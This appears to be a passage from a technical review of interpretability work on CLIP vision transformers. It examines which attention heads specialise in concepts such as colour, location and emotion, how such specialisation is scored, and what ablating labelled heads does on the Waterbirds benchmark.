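| Colour | L21.H0, L21.H9, L22.H10, L22.H11, L23.H8 | – | "Image with a purple color" |
| Geolocation | L21.H1, L21.H11, L22.H13, L23.H6 | – | "Picture taken in Cyprus" |
| Scene type | L22.H2, L23.H3 | L20.H6, L21.H8 | "Urban subway station" |
| People | L20.H4, L23.H4 | L21.H2, L21.H10 | "A photo of a woman" |
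| Objects | L22.H3 | L21.H7, L23.H7 | "A helmet" |
| Animals | L22.H6 | L23.H2 | "Image with a dragonfly" |
| Texture and pattern | L22.H0 | L23.H12 | "Image with houndstooth patterns" |
| Shape | L22.H1 | – | "An isosceles triangle" |
| Letters | L22.H8 | – | "A photo with the letter F" |
| Number | L23.H10 | – | "Image with six subjects" |
| Nature | L23.H5 | – | "Flowing water bodies" |
| Season | – | L22.H7 | "Crisp autumn leaves" |
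| Artistic style | – | L23.H13 | "Surreal digital collage" |

Sorting the heads takes some judgement. L22.H3 counts as an object head only if legs count as objects, and L23.H5 counts as a nature head only if a plume of smoke belongs in the same category as meadows and blossom. A stricter reader might find 17 or 18 heads with a complete theme instead of 20. Of the 20, one is in layer 20, four are in layer 21, nine are in layer 22 and six are in layer 23.

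The other 34 lists are mixed. For L20.H3, TextSpan returned a garbled phrase about wood carving, then phrases about Spain, Bora Bora, a preschool teacher and a breeze. For L21.H4, it returned phrases about dogs, a bridge, the letter R, dramatic skies and castle walls. Any property broad enough to cover either list would probably exclude nothing.

Five matching phrases are evidence of coherence, but only weak evidence of selectivity and no evidence of causal relevance. For a few heads, Gandelsman and colleagues add retrieved pictures or heatmaps, which strengthen the evidence. They removed labelled heads only in groups, so they didn't test how removing any single one affects the model.

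### Colour, shape and texture

Colour has five heads, more than any other concept, and their phrase lists are among the most consistent. The phrases for L21.H9 name blue, purple, pink and orange, followed by black and white. Those for L22.H10 name yellow, orange, green, pink and sepia. L22.H11, the main text's example of a colour head, is the least typical of the five. Four of its phrases describe pictures with little or no colour (charcoal grey, sepia, a white backdrop, high-contrast black and white), and red comes last. This head may mainly separate colourful pictures from colourless ones.

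There is some evidence that the five colour heads respond to colour itself rather than to coloured things, such as grass and sky. The pool contained phrases for such things, and TextSpan chose "A meadow" for L23.H5 and "Cloudy sky" for L22.H14, but it chose no such phrase for any of the colour heads. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a phrase about a meadow adds less once TextSpan has chosen one about green.

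Some of the five colour heads may be redundant. The lists suggest that the heads differ somewhat in what they encode, but we can't tell from five phrases whether L21.H9 encodes any colour information that L23.H8 lacks.

Shape has only one head, L22.H1, whose phrases name an arch, a triangle, an oval, a rectangle and a sphere. Gandelsman and colleagues also mapped which patches contributed to the direction for "isosceles triangle" and found that the main contributions came from the parts of the image that contained triangles. This suggests that the head responds to the triangles themselves and not merely to the kind of picture in which triangles are common. They chose this example, so it doesn't show how often the maps are this good, but the case for L22.H1 is one of the better ones.

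The evidence for texture includes a mistake. The main text calls L23.H12 a texture head and lists five phrases for it: pointillism, woven baskets, barcodes, houndstooth and quilted fabric. The appendix gives the same five phrases for L22.H0, and for L23.H12 it lists polka dots, stripes, checks, pointillism and the Galápagos Islands.

The appendix is probably right. A figure in the same paper shows pictures retrieved for L23.H12, with the same phrases about checks, stripes and polka dots that the appendix lists. Madasu and colleagues, who labelled the heads of what appears to be the same model, also label L22.H0 "Patterns". Both heads deal with surface pattern, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the finding that such heads exist. But an experimenter who relied on the main text to disable the head for woven and quilted textures would disable the wrong one. The figure also calls L22.H3 a location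 head, although both tables list objects for it.

There is less evidence for a head that specialises in artistic style than for one that specialises in texture. The closest candidate is L23.H13, whose phrases describe digital collage, cinematic portraits, magazine clippings and documentary photography, but also a museum. Three of the phrases for L20.H11 describe visual effects (retro filters, a cyberpunk look and tilt-shift, a technique that makes real scenes look like miniatures), but the other two are about Beijing and street fashion. Style seems to be spread over several heads in this model, mixed with other concepts.

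### Letters and numbers

The phrases listed for L22.H8 all concern single letters, which makes its list the most uniform in the catalogue. It is the only letter head, but it may not be the only one that carries information about letters, since N and J appear in the list for L23.H11, R in those for L20.H9 and L21.H4, and K in that for L20.H5. The list doesn't show whether L22.H8 also responds to whole words, which matters for attacks that use misleading text in a picture.

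Two of the phrases describing L23.H10, the counting head, are about groups (six subjects, four people) and three are about numbers (3, 10 and fifteen), so the head may respond to crowds and written numerals without counting anything. Its nearest neighbours for one photograph showed two objects, which suggests that it does respond to quantity, but this is only one example.

L20.H4 may be a better candidate for a counting head, although it isn't in the main text. Its phrases describe a pair of subjects, five subjects, a trio of friends, an adult and seven people, with no written numerals. But "seven people" might only mean "a crowd". Testing the head on otherwise matched photographs of three, four, five and six people would show whether its output changes with each additional person or only separates individuals from groups.

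### Objects, animals and people

"Objects" is the least informative label in the catalogue because almost every photograph contains objects. A useful concept has to exclude some inputs, and it isn't clear which inputs an object head should not respond to.

The lists of phrases are more specific than the label "object". L22.H3, the object head in the main text, has phrases for legs, a jacket, a helmet, a scarf and a table. Four of these are parts of the body or things that people wear, so "clothing" might describe the head better. L21.H7 has phrases for a pin, a thimble, a bookmark and a pen, all small items (the fifth phrase is about Rwanda). L23.H7 has phrases for a paddle, a ladder, a bowl, a table and a mysterious passageway. If these impressions are right, there are several heads for different kinds of object, and calling them all object heads hides the differences.

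The animal head, L22.H6, has a more consistent list: wildlife, soaring birds, dogs, a dragonfly and cats. These animals look very different, so a single visual feature such as fur can't explain the list. But "An image with dogs" appears in the top five for six different heads, including L21.H4, which also lists the bridge and the castle walls. L22.H6 seems to vary mainly with animals, but much of what CLIP represents about dogs is evidently elsewhere.

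Two neighbouring lists also show how the boundary of a concept can shift. The phrases for L23.H2 include a grouse, a penguin, dogs, cats and a magnolia, which together suggest living species. Those for L23.H14 include dogs, birds and fish, followed by bikes and boats. L23.H14 could be a head for a mixture of animals and vehicles, or for things that move. An experimenter would need pictures of parked bicycles or sleeping dogs to choose between these readings.

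Head L23.H4 specialises in people, with phrases for siblings, a young person, three people, a woman and a man. Gandelsman and colleagues don't include it in their main list, but they picked it at random as one of three heads for their retrieval test, where they call it a people head.

### Scene type and geolocation

Some heads deal with scene type, which is the kind of place a picture shows, such as a park, a kitchen or an airport. Others deal with geolocation, which is where in the world the picture was taken. An underground station in Seoul and one in Madrid have the same scene type but different geolocations.

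Some heads have phrases about kinds of place and others have phrases about particular places, and the published labels make the two easy to confuse. Gandelsman and colleagues call L22.H2 "Locations" and L21.H11 "Geo-locations". The phrases for L22.H2 describe an urban park, a home interior, a subway station, a busy street and boating on a lake, without naming a country or city. L23.H3 has a similar list, with a city square, a park, an airport terminal, an indoor scene and a hilltop hut. The phrases for L21.H11 all name particular places (the Arizona desert, Alberta, Rio de Janeiro, Cyprus and Seoul), as do those for L22.H13 (Thailand, the Netherlands, the southeastern United States, the Australian bush and Spain).

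Scene type is well supported as a description of L22.H2, because the five settings have so little else in common. Geolocation is harder to establish, because countries differ in terrain, vegetation and building style, and some of the phrases mention terrain. A head that varied with landscape could well end up with "Arizona desert" for sand, "Seoul" for high-rise buildings and "Cyprus" for a rocky coast. Place names are also common throughout the catalogue, appearing in 12 of the 16 lists for layer 20, most of which are mixed, so one or two in a list are very weak evidence of geolocation. It is much more convincing that four separate heads have place names in all five of their phrases.

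The best evidence that L22.H13 specialises in geolocation is a heatmap showing that its match with Paris came from the Eiffel Tower. General features of French terrain would not have produced that map, but a head that recognised famous landmarks would have, even if it could not tell a French street from a Dutch one. Photographs of ordinary streets would be a stronger test.

Some heads combine scene types with geolocations. The list for L22.H12 includes the Namib Desert and the Brazilian rainforest along with an ocean sunset, a countryside sunrise and a city at night, and Madasu and colleagues label the head "Landscapes". The list for L20.H8 includes Rioja, Borneo and Icelandic glaciers along with an oceanside scene and "Vibrant urban energy". The table omits both heads under a strict count because neither list keeps to one category.

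The distinction matters for the bird experiment because the misleading cue, a water or land background, is a scene type. Gandelsman and colleagues removed the geolocation heads and the scene-type heads together, so their result can't show which kind carried the cue. Sorting photographs by country, which Madasu and colleagues used to test location heads, is a much closer test of geolocation.

L22.H7 does something similar for time of year. Its first four phrases each describe a different season (a winter wonderland, spring blossom, autumn leaves and a photo taken in summer), and the fifth is "Posed shot". The main text doesn't mention this head, though its list is more systematic than that of L22.H3. A head for snow, flowers and foliage would produce much the same phrases. Testing L22.H7 on indoor pictures with seasonal clothing or decorations could help show whether it responds to the seasons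 themselves.

### Emotion

"Emotion" can refer to the expression on a face, the mood of a scene, or the feeling that a picture provokes in a viewer. These often differ. A photograph of blood on a floor may frighten people although it contains no face, and a crying child may make them feel pity rather than sadness. Studies of CLIP provide some evidence about each meaning, but none of them makes a case for an emotion head, although their combined evidence could easily be mistaken for one.

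In OpenCLIP's ViT-L, the four listed phrases that mention facial expressions belong to four different heads. The list for L20.H7 includes a grumpy expression along with energetic children, ceramic patterns, Bangkok and subdued moments. The list for L21.H10 includes a playful wink along with toddlers, textured plastic, a teacher and a group of seven people. The lists for L20.H14, which includes an overwhelmed expression, and L21.H5, which includes an inquisitive one, are also mixed.

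This is fairly good evidence against a head for facial expressions in the last four layers of this model. The pool evidently had at least four phrases for facial expressions, and a dedicated head could have collected them as L22.H8 collected letters. L21.H10 looks more like a head for people, since four of its phrases describe them.

L22.H15 is the closest candidate for a mood head. Its phrases are a contemplative urban view, a photograph revealing frustration, a celebratory atmosphere, "Captivating authenticity" and intense athletic competition. Madasu and colleagues label it "Emotions", but their language-model judges accepted only three of the five phrases as fitting.

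They report a stronger candidate, L21.H8 in OpenAI's ViT-L, which is labelled "Expressions" and whose five phrases all passed. (L21.H8 in the OpenCLIP model is a different head, with phrases about a coffee shop, a music store and a library.) They don't print the OpenAI head's phrases, so readers can't check whether "Expressions" refers to faces or, if it does, whether the head varies with the expression or just with the presence of a close-up face. In OpenCLIP's smaller ViT-B-16, L10.H7 has the same label, and three of its five phrases passed.

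*DeAR* also found emotion, using a different method. It pooled the TextSpan phrases from the heads in the last four layers of ViT-B-16, converted them to vectors with a separate language model, and clustered them by meaning. One of the 12 resulting clusters was emotion. Because the method clustered phrases rather than heads, an emotion cluster could form even if ten heads had only one phrase about emotion each. *DeAR* went on to use only colour, shape, texture, object and location, which it chose as frequent, clearly distinct and relevant to general recognition. It gives no example of an emotion head.

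The remaining evidence comes from a model trained for emotion. In *Don't Judge Before You CLIP*, Zalcher, Wasserman and colleagues (2025) adapted CLIP's ViT-L to predict how people respond to pictures, and called the result PerceptCLIP. They made small trainable changes to the attention weights and added a small classifier on top. For emotion, they trained it on EmoSet, which contains 118,102 images that people had labelled with one of eight emotions, such as awe, amusement, disgust and fear.

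They recorded the adapted model's prediction for an image, then ran the image again with one head's attention replaced by equal weights on every position, so that the class token no longer drew selectively on any part of the picture through that head. They ranked the heads by the average change in the prediction across many images. For the most influential heads, they compared the attention maps with those of the original CLIP. Attention had shifted towards blood in a picture labelled as fear, fire in one labelled as anger, and a girl with an open mouth and a thumbs-up in one labelled as excitement.

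Unlike phrase lists, the masking test measures whether the model's answer depends on where a head attends. But it doesn't identify an emotion head in CLIP. The training changed the query, key and value weights, so the tested heads differ slightly from the original ones. The test also doesn't show whether the same heads matter just as much for recognising dogs or kitchens. Zalcher and colleagues show images they selected for the largest changes in prediction, and an object head could also detect blood and fire.

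Another of their results is more informative about the original model. When they froze CLIP's weights and trained only the added classifier, accuracy on the eight emotions was already 84.5 per cent, compared with 85.28 per cent for the adapted version and about 12.5 per cent for guessing. CLIP's image vector therefore contains nearly everything the classifier needs to predict how people feel about these pictures. That information could easily come from many heads for people, objects, scenes and colours, without any head specialising in emotion.

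So no CLIP head has been shown to meet the definition of a specialised head for emotion. Head L21.H8 in OpenAI's model may be coherent if its label is right, but none of these studies tests whether it is selective or how removing it affects the model.

### The same concepts in other models

Madasu and colleagues applied TextSpan to six CLIP models. They labelled five lists by hand as examples and had ChatGPT label the rest. The table shows the labels of heads for which the judges accepted all five phrases. The models differ in size, patch width (the final number in the name) and training data. OpenAI used its own dataset, while LAION and DataComp are openly available.

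| Model | Heads examined | All five phrases fit | Colours | Locations | Objects | Other labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B-32 | 48 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Descriptive, Descriptions |
| DataComp ViT-B-32 | 48 | 11 | 3 | 1 | 5 | Subjects (2) |
| OpenAI ViT-B-16 | 48 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Settings (2), Visual (2), Animals, Subjects, Creative, Stylistic |
| LAION ViT-B-16 | 48 | 13 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Descriptions (3), Descriptive, Artwork, Aesthetics, Themes |
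| OpenAI ViT-L-14 | 64 | 16 | 1 | 9 | 2 | Animals, Expressions, Subjects, Descriptions |
| LAION ViT-L-14 | 64 | 21 | 4 | 4 | 1 | Shapes, Letters, Animals, People, Patterns, Nature, Landscapes, Subjects, Visual, Descriptive (2), Descriptions |

Colour and location heads appear in all six models. Object heads appear in five, and the sixth, OpenAI's ViT-B-16, has one that partly matches. Animal heads appear in three. Only the LAION ViT-L, the model Gandelsman and colleagues described, has heads whose entire list of descriptions fits shapes or letters. The LAION ViT-B-16 has a weaker letter head, L11.H11, whose list includes J, K and C but also a swirling eddy and an awe-inspiring sky.

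Some of the labels are too vague to count as concepts. The five phrases for L20.H14 in the LAION ViT-L describe an overwhelmed facial expression, a street performer, an antique sculpture, a celebration and a winter scene. The head is labelled "Descriptions", which would fit any phrase. Four of the 21 heads for this model have labels this vague. Of the other 17, all but the landscape head are also among the 20 heads in the first table.

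The location column is also ambiguous. ChatGPT labelled lists of countries "Locations" and sometimes labelled scenes "Settings", but it may not have separated the two consistently. The nine location heads in OpenAI's ViT-L could all be geolocation heads, or they could include some scene heads.

Different people can also give the same head different labels. *DeAR* describes heads in an OpenCLIP ViT-B-16 and counts layers from 1, so its layer 12 is layer 11 here. In this numbering, its object, colour and location heads are L11.H7, L11.H10 and L11.H0, and Madasu and colleagues give all three the same roles in the LAION ViT-B-16. But *DeAR* calls L10.H5 a texture head, while their list labels it "Artwork". The head's phrases include embroidery, woven baskets and grids in the style of Mondrian, so both names are reasonable. The agreement on the other three heads suggests that the two groups studied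 the same weights, so it is evidence that TextSpan gives repeatable results and shouldn't count as a second discovery of the same concepts.

The six models were trained separately, and heads for colour and location appeared with all three training datasets. This recurrence is real, but some of it may reflect the many phrases about colours and places in what is evidently a shared pool. The garbled phrase "Intrica wood carvingte", for instance, also appears in Madasu and colleagues' examples.

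Larger models seem to separate concepts more cleanly. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) scored the same six models for entanglement, where a lower score is better. The two ViT-L models scored 0.343 and 0.359, and the four ViT-B models scored between 0.437 and 0.541. A less accurate model can still have more heads for a given concept. The DataComp model has three colour heads and OpenAI's model of the same size has one, but the DataComp model recognised only 41.66 per cent of the dishes in Food-101, a set of food photographs, compared with 84.01 per cent for OpenAI's.

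Head numbers do not carry over from one model to another. L22.H13 is the geolocation head associated with the Eiffel Tower in the LAION ViT-L, but an animal head in OpenAI's ViT-L. L23.H10 is the counting head in the LAION model and a location head in OpenAI's. The architecture gives no reason to expect a match, because each layer adds up the outputs of its heads. Swapping two heads within a layer, along with their weights, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so the number attached to each role depends on the random initial weights.

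Published head numbers can be wrong even within one model. Madasu and colleagues' table of examples labels L23.H11 as a people head, with the same phrases that Gandelsman and colleagues list for L23.H4. Madasu and colleagues' own full list also assigns people to L23.H4. Before disabling a head based on a published label, it is worth rerunning TextSpan on the exact weights in use.

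## How many heads are specialised, and how is the degree scored?

Several papers compute a score from TextSpan's phrases instead of sorting the phrase lists by hand, so researchers can score many models. By the most detailed score, about a quarter of the heads in CLIP's last four layers have phrases that all fit one label.

### The Concept Consistency Score

Madasu and colleagues give each head a Concept Consistency Score (CCS) from 0 to 5, in four steps:

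1. Run TextSpan on the head and keep the top five phrases.
2. Have ChatGPT infer a label that names the phrases' common property.
3. Ask three language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet) whether each phrase fits the label.
4. Count the phrases that all three models accept.

As a formula, with T_i for the i-th phrase and C_h for the label of head h:

CCS(h) = Σ_i 1[T_i fits C_h]

The bracket equals 1 if the judges are unanimous and 0 otherwise. Madasu and colleagues call a score of 5 high, 3 moderate, and 0 or 1 low, but they don't label scores of 2 or 4. Here is one head of each kind from the LAION ViT-L, with layers and heads counted from 0.

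| Head | Label | Score | Phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| L23.H5 | Nature | 5 | tree branches, flowing water, a meadow, a smoky plume, spring blossom |
| L23.H0 | Material | 3 | wood carving (garbled), night-time illumination, woven fabric, shattered glass, food |
| L21.H6 | Professions | 0 or 1 | Italian pizzerias, a motorsport race, street fashion, an animal trainer, a leg |

Madasu and colleagues publish the totals but not the judgements on individual phrases, which are easy to guess. Wood, fabric and glass are materials, while illumination and food are not. In the last list, only the phrase about an animal trainer mentions a profession.

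The score depends on how broad the label is. If ChatGPT had called L23.H5 "Plants", the judges would probably have rejected the water and the smoke, and the same head would have scored 3. A label that fits anything raises the score. Across the six models that Madasu and colleagues scored, 79 heads scored 5, and 13 of these are labelled "Descriptions", "Descriptive" or "Visual".

ChatGPT labelled other lists "Diverse", "Varied" or something similar, and these lists belong to 17 of the 36 heads with low scores. "Descriptive" is just as uninformative as "Diverse", but a judge can agree that a single phrase is descriptive and hardly that it is diverse. A list with no clear theme can therefore score 5 or 0 depending on which of these labels ChatGPT chose.

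### How many heads score 5

The table converts the published shares into numbers of heads. It covers only the last four layers of each model.

| Model | Score 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Share scoring 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B-32 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 13 | 15 | 8 | 16.7 |
| DataComp ViT-B-32 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 22.9 |
| OpenAI ViT-B-16 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 14 | 14 | 10 | 20.8 |
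| LAION ViT-B-16 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 27.1 |
| OpenAI ViT-L-14 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 13 | 13 | 16 | 25.0 |
| LAION ViT-L-14 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 19 | 21 | 32.8 |

79 of 320 heads (25 per cent) score 5. Leaving out the 13 with empty labels reduces this to 66, or 21 per cent. About half of all heads score 3 or 4, so there is no clear divide between specialised heads and the rest.

A quarter of the late heads is a much smaller share of all the heads in a model. In the LAION ViT-L, the 21 top-scoring heads are 5.5 per cent of the model's 384 heads, most of which have no score. A score of 5 is evidence only of coherence, so the share of late heads that meet the full definition could be well below a quarter, although gaps in the description pool may hide some specialised heads.

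Madasu and colleagues conclude that larger models and richer training data produce more consistent heads. For each architecture, the OpenCLIP model has more heads scoring 5 than OpenAI's. Among OpenAI's three models, which have the same training data, the proportion of heads scoring 5 rises from 16.7 to 20.8 to 25 per cent.

I don't think six models can establish either effect, let alone separate the two.

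Each combination of architecture and training data occurs only once, so we can't tell how much the count would vary if the same model were retrained with a different random seed. The gaps between models are also small. If we treat heads as independent draws, the gap within each architecture is at most about one standard error, and the gap between the lowest and highest of the six models is about two.

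The effect of model size is also hard to isolate, because ViT-B-32 and ViT-B-16 differ mainly in patch width, and the last four layers are a larger share of a ViT-B than of a ViT-L. The trend also depends on counting only top scores. OpenAI's ViT-L has a mean score of 3.1, below the 3.3 and 3.4 of OpenAI's two smaller models.

The DataComp model fits poorly with the claim about richer data. It is much less accurate than OpenAI's model of the same architecture, but it has more heads scoring 5 and more scoring 0.

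### How well the judges match a person

To check the language models' verdicts, one of the paper's three authors rated 100 phrases from three of the models against their labels. Madasu and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement rate and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Kappa was between 0.81 and 0.83. The judges accept two-thirds of all phrases, so a person who accepted the same share at random would agree with them 56 per cent of the time. A kappa of 0.82 therefore means agreement on about 92 per cent of phrases.

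That is high for single phrases, but a score of 5 needs five correct verdicts. If the disagreements were spread evenly, about a third of heads would have at least one phrase on which the person and the judges disagreed.

The exact figures are also doubtful. For yes-or-no ratings, the usual versions of Spearman's and Kendall's correlations are equal, and kappa cannot exceed them. But for OpenAI's ViT-B-32, the paper gives a kappa of 0.821, a Spearman correlation of 0.737 and a Kendall correlation of 0.781. These can't all be right unless the ratings had more than two levels.

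The figures are consistent with each other in an earlier version of the work, *Quantifying Interpretability in CLIP Models with Concept Consistency* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025), which used 50 phrases and GPT-4o as the only judge. Its kappa values ranged from 0.68 to 0.76.

Both versions report the same distribution of scores, even though two extra judges with a veto should have lowered some of them. Either Gemini and Claude accepted every phrase that GPT-4o had accepted, out of 1,600 in total, or the distribution is still based on GPT-4o's judgements alone.

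Even perfect agreement would leave the labels untested, because the annotator judged only whether a phrase fitted the label ChatGPT had already chosen. People and language models will readily agree that a phrase fits a label as broad as "Descriptions". A harder test would be to have several people name the theme of each list without seeing the label.

### The association and entanglement scores

Madasu, Lal and Howard had already scored the same six models with Gandelsman in 2024, in *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*. Their association score is the share of heads for which at least three of the five phrases match the label. They judged the matches by hand. The CCS distribution also gives the share of heads that meet this cut-off, so we can compare the two.

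| Model | Association score, by hand (%) | CCS of 3 or more (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B-32 | 43.7 | 75.0 |
| DataComp ViT-B-32 | 14.5 | 62.5 |
| OpenAI ViT-B-16 | 35.4 | 79.2 |
| LAION ViT-B-16 | 16.6 | 77.1 |
| OpenAI ViT-L-14 | 45.3 | 65.6 |
| LAION ViT-L-14 | 56.2 | 84.4 |

In the LAION ViT-B-16, the hand count found 8 heads with at least three matching phrases, while the later method found 37, including 13 with five. ChatGPT may have labelled some heads differently the second time, so the language models' leniency may not explain the whole gap. But the estimated share of specialised heads depends more on how the phrases are labelled and judged than on which CLIP model is scored.

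The entanglement score measures how often heads share a label, and is zero if every head has its own. The ViT-L models' lower scores therefore show less duplication, but not necessarily more specialisation. A model with five pure colour heads scores worse than a model with one, even if all five meet every condition for a specialised head. The score also depends on how ChatGPT words the labels. If it calls two heads' lists "Locations", changing one label to "Settings" lowers the score.

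### Concept Entropy

*DeAR* takes its labels from clusters of TextSpan phrases rather than from a language model. The HDBSCAN algorithm found 12 clusters without a preset number, and *DeAR* keeps five of them: colour, shape, texture, object and location.

Each of a head's phrases then goes to the cluster whose centre has the highest cosine similarity to it. If P(c) is the fraction of the head's phrases in cluster c, the head's Concept Entropy is

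H = −Σ_c P(c) log₂ P(c)

Suppose a head has ten phrases, nine about colour and one about texture. Its entropy is −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47 bits. If all ten were about colour, the entropy would be 0. A head with two phrases for each of the five attributes has an entropy of log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, the maximum for five clusters.

Entropy also reflects how the phrases that don't fit a head's label are distributed, which CCS does not measure. For example, two heads that each have three phrases about colour out of five would both have a CCS of 3 for the label "Colours". A head whose other two phrases are both about texture has an entropy of 0.97 bits, while a head with one about texture and one about location has an entropy of 1.37 bits.

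*DeAR* classes low-entropy heads as attribute heads, high-entropy heads as generalisation heads, and those in between as mixed heads. The main text gives neither the cut-offs nor the number of heads in each group, so it doesn't show how common specialisation is. High entropy also doesn't necessarily show that a head generalises, since a head whose output the phrases describe badly would have high entropy too.

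The method has trouble with phrases near the boundaries between clusters. *DeAR* presents L12.H5 (with layers counted from 1) as a clear example of a shape head. Three of its six listed phrases are an octagon, a rectangular object and a scalene triangle, but the other three are a wavy pattern, a herringbone pattern and a polka dot. If those last three counted as texture, the entropy of the six phrases would be one bit. The method also assigns a phrase that fits no cluster to the nearest one, which can make a list look more or less concentrated than it is.

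*DeAR* uses the groups to adapt CLIP to new tasks from a few examples. The difficulty is learning the new classes without getting worse at others. *DeAR* adds trainable tokens for the five attributes to the late layers and controls which heads can use them. A colour head can use the colour token but not the other four. Generalisation heads and specialists in other concepts, such as numbers, keep the original tokens and the new ones apart. Mixed heads have no restrictions.

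For each of 11 datasets, the researchers trained on some of the classes, using 16 images per class, then tested on those classes and on unseen ones. They combined the two accuracies in a harmonic mean, which is low if either accuracy is low.

| Treatment of the late heads | Trained classes (%) | Unseen classes (%) | Harmonic mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All isolated from the new tokens | 81.25 | 80.12 | 80.68 |
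| All unrestricted | 85.31 | 76.98 | 80.93 |
| By role | 85.94 | 79.73 | 82.72 |

The best earlier method in their comparison reached 81.24. Treating heads by role gave nearly the same accuracy on unseen classes as isolating every head, and slightly higher accuracy on the trained classes than restricting none. So the split is useful, but these comparisons don't show that the roles are right. Both alternatives treat every head alike, and isolating some heads while leaving others open might help no matter which heads are chosen. Randomly shuffling the roles among the heads would test this.

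### Scoring words and scoring images

All four scores are calculated from text. CCS, the association score and Concept Entropy measure whether a head's phrases are consistent with one another, and the entanglement score compares labels derived from those phrases. Images are used only when TextSpan selects the phrases, so none of the scores measures how the head behaves on images. A head gets the same CCS whether its five phrases explain most of the variation in its output or very little.

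CCS also judges each head's phrases against a label derived from those same phrases. ChatGPT picks the word that best fits the five phrases, so some agreement is built in, and a few phrases can share a theme by chance. Inferring the label from the first five phrases and testing it on the next five would remove part of this circularity. Testing it on labelled photographs would be better still. Madasu and colleagues disable high-scoring heads and measure the loss in accuracy, but they don't use the result to score any head.

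Other studies score heads without phrases, but they measure different things. *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) measures how well the attention that each patch receives in a head separates objects from background. A score of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. The average was 0.606 for a model with full attention and 0.577 for one that restricted attention to local windows. The score measures where a head attends, so a colour head and a shape head that both attend to the object would score the same.

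*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) is more sceptical. It measured whether a few of the 12 heads in a layer of a vision transformer dominate the layer's activity, or its contribution to the model's classification, and compared the real heads with random groupings of the same internal dimensions. The real heads were only slightly more concentrated, and the difference was well within the variation across the dataset. The paper concludes that the heads are "minimally specialized". This result is compatible with colour heads, which could be active on nearly every image because nearly every image contains colour. But it is evidence against the idea that each image activates only a few expert heads.

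*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) starts with a concept and looks for heads that carry it. It tested whether each head attends to the concept's direction and preserves it in its output, and compared the results with those for 5,000 random directions. In every model tested, each concept had at least one head that passed, with a median of six heads per concept. Several heads can therefore carry the same concept, but the test doesn't count how many other concepts each head carries.

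## What happens to the model when labelled heads are removed?

CCS and similar scores are calculated from a head's phrases, whereas removing the head tests whether the model relies on it for the concept in its label. If a head specialises in location, a model without it should get worse at identifying which country a photograph comes from, and this prediction can fail however the label is worded.

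### What a good test needs

A good test of a label compares the effect of removing the labelled heads with that of removing the same number of random heads from the same layers, because a fall in accuracy alone doesn't confirm the label. It also includes a task that removing the labelled heads should not harm.

Suppose that removing five location heads lowers a model's accuracy at naming countries by 9 points. If removing five matched random heads lowers it by 8 points, the label explains very little of the drop. If removing the location heads also lowers accuracy at naming dog breeds by 9 points, the heads are important but not specialised in location. It also helps to remove animal heads and check that accuracy falls for dog breeds but not for countries, because naming countries might simply be more sensitive to the removal of heads.

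The effect of removing randomly chosen heads varies a lot from draw to draw, so a good control uses many draws and reports their spread. With only five draws, removing a labelled set that was no better than a random one would still have a larger effect than all five one time in six.

Studies also differ in what they do to a head. Some replace its output with an average, some set it to zero, and some redirect its attention. (Others reverse the sign of the output or edit single directions within the head.)

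### Removing location heads from a bird classifier

Gandelsman and colleagues tested their location labels on Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting cut-out photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto scenes of water or land. The model has to identify the kind of bird, and it tends to make mistakes when the background doesn't match. Worst-group accuracy is its lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background.

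Gandelsman and colleagues read the TextSpan lists, marked by hand every head that seemed to relate to geolocation or scene type, and mean-ablated those heads' direct contributions. As a control, they removed ten random heads in each of five trials and kept the best result.

| Model | Intact (%) | Best of five random draws (%) | Location heads removed (%) | Random gain as a share of the full gain |
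|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 45.6 | 52.3 | 57.5 | 56% |
| ViT-L-14 | 47.7 | 57.7 | 72.9 | 40% |
| ViT-H-14 | 37.2 | 37.0 | 43.3 | none |

Later papers build on the 25-point gain in ViT-L, but removing randomly chosen heads gained 10 points in the best draw. In ViT-B, the best random draw gave more than half the gain from removing the labelled heads. In ViT-H, removing random heads didn't help at all, but removing the location heads gained only 6 points, and accuracy on the worst group stayed below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two classes.

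Keeping the best of five random draws favours the control, so a typical draw presumably did worse. Luck is also an unlikely explanation, because if the location labels were uninformative, the chosen heads would beat all five draws in all three models only about once in 216 tries.

The control is only loosely matched, though. The paper doesn't state how many location heads the researchers removed (the phrase lists for ViT-L suggest eight to ten) or which layers the random heads came from. If the random heads came from the last four layers of ViT-L, and eight of those 64 heads deal with location, about three in four random draws would include at least one location head, which could account for some of the gain from removing random heads.

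The results for the four groups are more convincing than the worst-group figures. The table shows accuracy before and after removing the location heads.

| Bird and background | ViT-B-16 (%) | ViT-L-14 (%) | ViT-H-14 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 86.1 → 80.5 | 93.1 → 92.1 | 69.8 → 62.3 |
| Waterbird on land | 63.5 → 81.6 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 37.2 → 43.3 |
| Landbird on water | 45.6 → 57.5 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 71.0 → 87.9 |
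| Landbird on land | 96.1 → 94.3 | 94.8 → 94.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 |

Accuracy improved in every model on both groups with a misleading background, landbirds over water and waterbirds over land. If the models had only become more likely to answer "landbird", accuracy on waterbirds over land would have fallen. Accuracy on waterbirds over water fell in every model, as expected if the water had been helping. These results are good evidence that the removed heads carried information about the background. The paper doesn't break down the results of the random draws by group, so we can't tell whether they helped in the same way.

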